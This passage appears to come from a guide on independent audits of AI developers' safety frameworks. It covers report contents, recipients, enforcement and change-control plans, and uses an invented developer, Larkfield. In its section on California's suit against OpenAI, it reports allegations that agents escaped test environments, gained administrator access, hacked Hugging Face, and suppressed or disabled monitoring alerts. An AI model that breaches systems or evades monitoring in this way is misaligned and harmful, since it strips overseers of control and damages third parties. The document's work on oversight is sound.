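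Allegations of breaches are often disputes about definitions. In April 2026, gentic.news described an analysis claiming that Anthropic might have violated a procedural requirement of its policy. The dispute was partly about what "public deployment" means. The critic conceded that the details probably mattered little for the risk of catastrophe, but thought they revealed "an organizational inability to create and follow a checklist". The article is a secondhand account of one person's analysis, which isn't enough to establish a breach. xAI's release of Grok 4 without the model card it had promised is a clearer case, because anyone could see that the card was missing.

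The definition of public deployment matters to an assessor even if the allegation is wrong. Anthropic's current policy requires the company to publish a risk analysis when it publicly deploys a significantly more capable model. If Larkfield had the same rule and gave such a model to 300 selected customers, it could call the release private, while a critic could call it public because none of the customers worked for Larkfield. The assessor should ask Larkfield for a written definition before the review begins and check whether it used the same one for earlier releases. If Larkfield wrote the definition only after someone complained, the assessor should report the result under each reading.

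## Reporting findings, acting on them and keeping them current

An assessor's findings change what a developer does only if someone with authority reads them, understands their scope and acts before they go out of date. A bare verdict such as "compliant" gives a board or regulator very little to act on.

### What the report must state

Suppose the assessor has finished its 2028 review of Larkfield, the invented developer. Larkfield published its risk analysis of one internal model, Model C, twelve days late, and never decided whether another, Model D, needed one. The assessor's report might contain these entries.

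| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scope | Whether Larkfield kept its promise to analyse the risks of new internal models between January 1 and December 31, 2028. The assessor did not judge whether the promise is strict enough. |
| Criteria | The framework in force on each date, and Larkfield's two controls: a decision within 14 days of first use, and publication within 30 days of deciding that the risks are significantly greater |
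| Evidence seen | Access logs for all four new models, three signed decisions, two published analyses and interviews with nine employees |
| Evidence refused | The internal messages of the team that built Model D. Larkfield cited trade secrets. |
| Confidence | High on the dates for Models A, B and C, because the logs, signatures and interviews agree. Low on why nobody made a decision about Model D. |
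| Findings | One minor breach (Model C). One failed control (Model D), which leaves compliance undetermined. |
| Remedies | The safety officer decides on Model D within 14 days, and staff stop using it until then. Lawyers start reviewing redactions while the experts are still writing. The assessor checks both changes on March 31, 2029. |
| Expiry | December 31, 2029, or earlier if Larkfield rewrites the promise, replaces its logging system or finds another model without a decision |

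The assessor should state its confidence in each finding separately. A single confidence rating for the whole report would make the weak conclusion about Model D look as well supported as the dates for Model C.

Each remedy needs a responsible person, a deadline and a way to check that it was carried out. If the assessor only told Larkfield to "strengthen its internal processes", Larkfield could hold one meeting and claim to have complied.

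Developers have good reasons to want to see a draft of the report. They can correct factual errors and point out details that would help an attacker, but they can also use the review to soften the conclusions. The assessor should keep both the draft and the final version, and state in the final report how many findings it changed after the developer's comments, and why.

### Who should see the findings

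| Recipient | What it can receive | What it can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The board | The full report, including trade secrets | Order a correction, delay a release or replace an executive | Directors want the company to grow and may keep bad news private |
| The regulator | The full report, if the law protects confidential material | Investigate, sue or use any power it has over the model | It may be slow or lack staff who understand the findings |
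| The public | A version without dangerous or commercially sensitive details | Customers can leave, and outside experts can challenge the reasoning | Readers can't check what the redactions hide |

Existing arrangements differ in who receives the findings. California's AB 1405 gives the report to the client and does not require anyone to publish it. Transluce will give its unredacted findings on OpenAI to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, while the public will get a redacted report. The FRONTIER Act would require a licensed verifier to report to the government and the developer at the same time.

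Delivering findings to the developer and the regulator at the same time is the best of these rules, because a developer that receives them first can spend weeks disputing them before the regulator sees them. Publication can come a little later when a finding describes a working attack, provided the report sets a publication date that the developer can't extend alone.

Employees are another source of information for the board and the regulator. According to the law firm O'Melveny, SB 53 requires large developers to give employees an anonymous internal process for reporting catastrophic risks and any failure by the company to make disclosures the law requires. An assessor that finds a problem should ask whether anyone had already reported it. If someone had, the assessor's report needs a finding about management as well as one about the problem.

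### Responses to a failure

How severe the response should be depends on what the failure allowed to happen. The table shows the position in December 2026.

| Response | When it fits | Who can compel it |
|---|---|---|
| Correction plan | A report was late or a decision is missing | The board. The European Commission can also require a developer to reduce a risk under the AI Act. |
| Public correction | The developer misstated how well it follows its framework | The board. California's Attorney General can sue over a false statement. |
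| Fine | The developer broke a legal duty or, in California, its own framework | The Commission, or a court in a suit by the Attorney General |
| Delayed or restricted release | A safeguard failed its test, or nobody tested it | The developer's officers and board. The Commission can restrict a model or order its withdrawal in the EU. SB 53 gives California no such power. |
| Halt to training or internal testing | The danger arises before release | The developer's officers and board, or a court by injunction. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend development for up to 90 days. |

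An AI assessor can only refuse to give a favourable report or withdraw one it has already given. A European notified body has more power because it can suspend or withdraw a device's certificate, which stops the manufacturer from lawfully selling the device.

A developer could give the assessor more influence by contract. Larkfield might agree that if it misses a deadline in the correction plan, the assessor will inform the regulator within five days. It could also agree to hold a release until the assessor has seen the result of any missing safeguard test. Larkfield could refuse to renew such a contract, but outsiders would know if it did.

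Public officials sometimes make demands that they can't enforce directly. In the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, a group of state attorneys general publicly called on OpenAI to stop the testing that had led to its security breach until it could show that the testing was safe, and to protect employees who report harmful conduct. A state that wanted to force OpenAI to stop would still have had to persuade a court.

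### The objection that testing changes little

Miranda Bogen, who directs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) and previously led responsible AI strategy at Meta, thinks outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) reports that she pointed to the limits of third-party checks in finance and aviation.

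The table of responses supports her view, at least in the United States. If an assessor finds a dangerous flaw a week before launch, the people who can quickly stop the launch are mostly those who planned it. A report is still somewhat useful without stronger powers, because a regulator can't punish a breach that nobody has found. But it is much more useful when the law requires a developer to correct serious failures and lets an official delay a release until it has.

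Assessment can also make things worse by reassuring people who should still be worried. Suppose a hospital plans to test Larkfield's assistant before letting nurses use it, but cancels the tests after reading that Larkfield "passed an independent safety review". If the review only checked whether Larkfield published its risk analyses on time, patients are now less safe than they would have been without it. The assessor can reduce this danger by putting the question it answered in the report's title and by reserving the right to publicly contradict the developer's advertising.

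CDT has other concerns about the current enthusiasm for outside assessment. In a September paper, Bogen and co-authors warn that companies could capture the system and rules could become "regulatory moats" that protect established companies from competitors. An expert raised a similar concern in Fortune (2026) after OpenAI called in August for California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against the year before. Graded reviews would reduce this problem, since small developers with less dangerous models wouldn't have to pay for a full audit.

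The paper also notes that industry proposals mostly concern catastrophic risk and may therefore miss harm to civil rights and liberties. An assessor of safety frameworks can do little about this except state the omission clearly in its scope, so someone else has to assess whether Larkfield's model discriminates against job applicants.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco Superior Court. The suit followed the July attack on Hugging Face and other incidents in which OpenAI's agents got into systems without permission. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes these main allegations:

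- OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, and this was misleading.
- It deliberately left out or removed, during training and experiments, the protections that it builds into its public models.
- It missed or ignored signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped their test environment.
- Its agents compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure and gained administrator-level access to critical systems.
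- It obstructed the state's investigation by refusing to give details of all the incidents that it knew about.

California says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with some public information, "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted communications (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). If that is accurate, a regulator with legal power to demand records still knew less than METR's team did after six days on site. Laws requiring an assessor's unredacted findings to go straight to the regulator would avoid some of this conflict.

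The state is suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It also claims that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning that it affects a community or a considerable number of people. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value.

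The complaint's caption cites the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute, but not SB 53. The opening paragraphs allege that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" without naming SB 53 or the Preparedness Framework. Those policies could include the framework, unpublished rules for running tests, or both. The allegation is too general to show that the case depends on a breach of the framework, so an assessor shouldn't rely on it to cite the case as a test of SB 53.

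California wants injunctions, the return of money or property that OpenAI acquired through unfair competition, and any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also wants civil penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, less than half the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. The court could count violations differently, for example by treating each misleading statement as a separate violation. The injunction could matter much more, because it would force OpenAI to set up monitoring systems and secure testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*.

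OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports him saying that since the attack OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for recognising when agents act against its instructions. He also told CBS News, in a statement reported in *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, that OpenAI had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office and would continue to.

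Other developers have the same problem, which may help OpenAI argue that its precautions were reasonable for the industry, but this doesn't address the allegation that OpenAI misled people about those precautions. No court has ruled on any of this. The figure of more than 80 incidents also needs care, because it comes from OpenAI's own reports of losing control of agents during testing, and not all of the incidents were cyberattacks.

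Four days before the state sued, several advocacy groups filed a much broader case against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same Unfair Competition Law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) argues that there is no reliable way to control these companies' AI systems. The groups want to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Their argument resembles a negative adequacy review of the whole industry, whereas California's case mainly concerns one company's conduct. A court would need much more evidence to accept the broader claim, and an order to stop development would be far harder to supervise than an order to secure a test environment.

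### How findings go stale

A finding about a past event, such as Larkfield's late publication of its analysis of Model C, remains true whatever Larkfield does later. Findings about whether a safeguard works stay valid for much less time, because they depend on the model, the attackers and the staff who operate the safeguard.

According to the Associated Press, Bonta noted in the state's case against OpenAI that the company reported in early October that agents in use internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, OpenAI published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. A favourable review of a monitoring system therefore applies only to models like those it monitored at the time. The company can make the finding obsolete by running a stronger model, even if the monitoring software stays the same.

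Some findings last longer than others. If Larkfield's rules let the safety officer block a release, the assessor can rely on that until Larkfield changes the rules, although a new chief executive might make the officer less willing to use the power. A test of the weapons filter could be out of date as soon as someone publishes a new way around it. The assessor should therefore attach the expiry conditions to individual findings as well as to the report.

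### Approving changes in advance

Larkfield updates its chat assistant too often for an assessor to repeat a full review each time, but a year of small updates might produce a very different product.

The FDA has a procedure for medical software with the same problem. Under a predetermined change control plan, a manufacturer gets approval for certain future changes when it submits the original device. Congress gave the agency explicit authority for these plans in December 2022, and the FDA finalised guidance on plans for AI software two years later. For Stitchline, the invented wound app, the procedure would work like this:

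1. **Planned changes.** The manufacturer lists specific changes that it expects to make. It might retrain the app on more photographs of dark skin and add support for a new phone camera. The app must keep its intended use, so the plan couldn't extend it to burns.
2. **Test protocol.** The manufacturer explains how it will collect data, retrain the app, test each new version and release it. It sets the pass marks in advance and keeps the test photographs separate from those used in training.
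3. **Impact assessment.** It compares the app with and without each change, considers how the changes might interact, and explains how the protocol will control the risks. For example, retraining on dark skin might make the app less accurate on pale skin.
4. **Review and use.** The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the listed changes without a new submission, provided it follows the protocol and records the results. If a version fails, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan.

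A frontier developer could use a similar plan for routine updates, with an outside assessor taking the FDA's place. The main difficulty is that a general-purpose model has no statement of intended use, which for Stitchline sets the outer limit of what a plan can allow. The developer's plan would need to limit the model's abilities, tools and users instead.

Here is a draft for Larkfield's public assistant. The numbers are invented, but they follow from Larkfield's risk tolerance, a 0.01% yearly chance of a mass-casualty biological attack.

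| Part | Draft |
|---|---|
| Planned changes | Up to 12 updates a year that correct errors, change the assistant's tone or retrain the weapons filter on newly discovered attacks |
| Changes outside the plan | A new underlying model, a new tool, a new group of users or any change meant to make the filter less strict |
| Test of the filter | Outside testers make 473 serious attempts to get help with a weapon. The update fails if more than one succeeds. |
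| Test of ability | An automated test of laboratory planning before each update, and a new study with volunteers every six months or whenever the automated score rises noticeably |
| Impact assessment | Further training could weaken the model's refusals or make it better at planning. A stricter filter could block legitimate biologists and push them towards the unfiltered version. |
| Approval | The assessor approves the plan. The safety officer signs each update and sends the results to the assessor within five days. |
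| End of the plan | After 12 months, after a serious incident, or when 12% of volunteers complete the planning tasks with the model's help |

The filter test uses 473 attempts and allows one success so that it rejects fewer good updates. A simpler test, with about 300 attempts and no successes allowed, would also give 95% confidence that the filter meets its 1% limit. But a good filter that lets through one attempt in 1,000 would fail the simpler test about 26% of the time, or roughly three times in a year of monthly updates. It would fail the 473-attempt test only about 8% of the time, or roughly once a year.

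Larkfield must choose the number of attempts before it starts, because adding attempts until the result looked acceptable would give a bad filter many more chances to pass.

The 12% limit comes from the risk model in Larkfield's framework. If 12% of volunteers succeed, the yearly risk is 0.5% without safeguards and 0.01% with them, which uses up the whole tolerance.

The assessor should compare every update with the model that received the last full review, not with the previous month's version. This avoids the "predicate creep" of the FDA's 510(k) route, in which each new medical device is compared with an earlier one and small changes can add up to a large one.

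### Yearly reviews and triggered reviews

A yearly review is easy to plan, and the developer can't avoid it by calling a release an "update". It is also the best time to examine slow changes, such as a safety team that has lost half its staff. But if Larkfield's releases are spread evenly over the year, the average model has been in use for six months before the assessor reviews it.

If a review takes place before each major release, its findings can still affect the release decision. It also puts the assessor under pressure, since every extra day of testing may delay the launch. A model that only employees use might never trigger a review, so the developer should treat the start of widespread internal use as a release.

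A review after an incident can examine a real failure while logs and memories are fresh, but the harm has already happened. The review also depends on someone noticing the incident. According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI says it learned of the Hugging Face attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. Credible reports from outsiders must therefore be able to trigger a review, as well as the developer's own alerts.

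Larkfield needs all of these reviews, but they needn't be equally thorough. The assessor could examine the whole organisation once a year, check the safeguards and decisions for each major release, and begin an incident review within a few days of a credible report. Routine updates would follow the change plan approved in advance. If the assessor finds that an incident had the same cause as an earlier breach, it should reopen the earlier finding rather than wait for the next yearly review.

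### When the developer rewrites its framework

Sometimes a developer changes its commitments while the model and safeguards stay the same. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic revised its safety framework to replace its general pledge to pause with narrower commitments to delay.

Anthropic's main reason is that a pause by one careful developer may not make the world safer if others keep going, because less careful companies would then set the pace.

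Critics such as the Future of Life Institute, which wants Anthropic to reverse the change, have a point, because a promise to pause matters most when pausing is hardest to do. Anthropic also already had competitors that might not pause when it made the promise in 2023. But Anthropic made the revision public, and a company that openly drops a promise it no longer intends to keep is easier to hold to account than one that leaves the promise in place and ignores it.

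An assessor can apply both the old and revised frameworks to the models that came after the revision and report whether the old one would have required a pause, without deciding who is right about the strategy. If a pause would have been required, the revision had an immediate effect on safety; otherwise, it has so far changed only what outsiders can expect in future.

Other revisions need the same treatment, and a change log makes this much easier. The table shows how a log might record four changes by Anthropic and OpenAI.

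| Change | Before | After | Stated reason | What the assessor should ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Evaluations every three months | Every six months | Extra time had let staff improve the tests | Did the later tests improve? |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A model could be deployed only if its risk score after safeguards was "medium" or lower | A High-capability model can be deployed once its safeguards reduce the risk enough | The revision focuses on safeguards for more capable future models | Would the old rule have held back any model released since? |
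| Anthropic, February 2026 | A general pledge to pause without adequate safeguards | Delays in two narrower situations | One developer's pause may not reduce the overall risk | Would the old policy have required a pause? |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Cyber operations mentioned in the policy | No mention | None in the policy | What had the company's latest cyber tests shown? |

The "before" entry for OpenAI comes from the first version of its framework, in which OpenAI also barred further development of any model that still scored above "high" after safeguards. In the 2025 version, OpenAI explained that it was concentrating on the safeguards it expected more capable models to need. Both texts are public, but outsiders can't see which test results the company had when it made the change.

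To check a developer's stated reason for revising its framework, the assessor needs an internal log with the date of each draft, the person who proposed it, and the evidence available at the time. Suppose Larkfield's volunteer study finds on May 3 that its next model raises the success rate to 13%. A week later, someone proposes moving the capability threshold from 10% to 15%, and on May 20 Larkfield publishes the revision "to reflect advances in testing". The public sees only the May 20 date, but an assessor with the log can see that Larkfield moved the threshold after its model had crossed it, and can ask for proof that testing had advanced.

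The log should also include new interpretations of old wording. In February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments, and therefore California law, by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputed this, called its framework's wording "ambiguous" and clarified it in a safety report. A dated record of how OpenAI understood that wording before the release would help an assessor tell whether the company was explaining its existing rule or making a new one.
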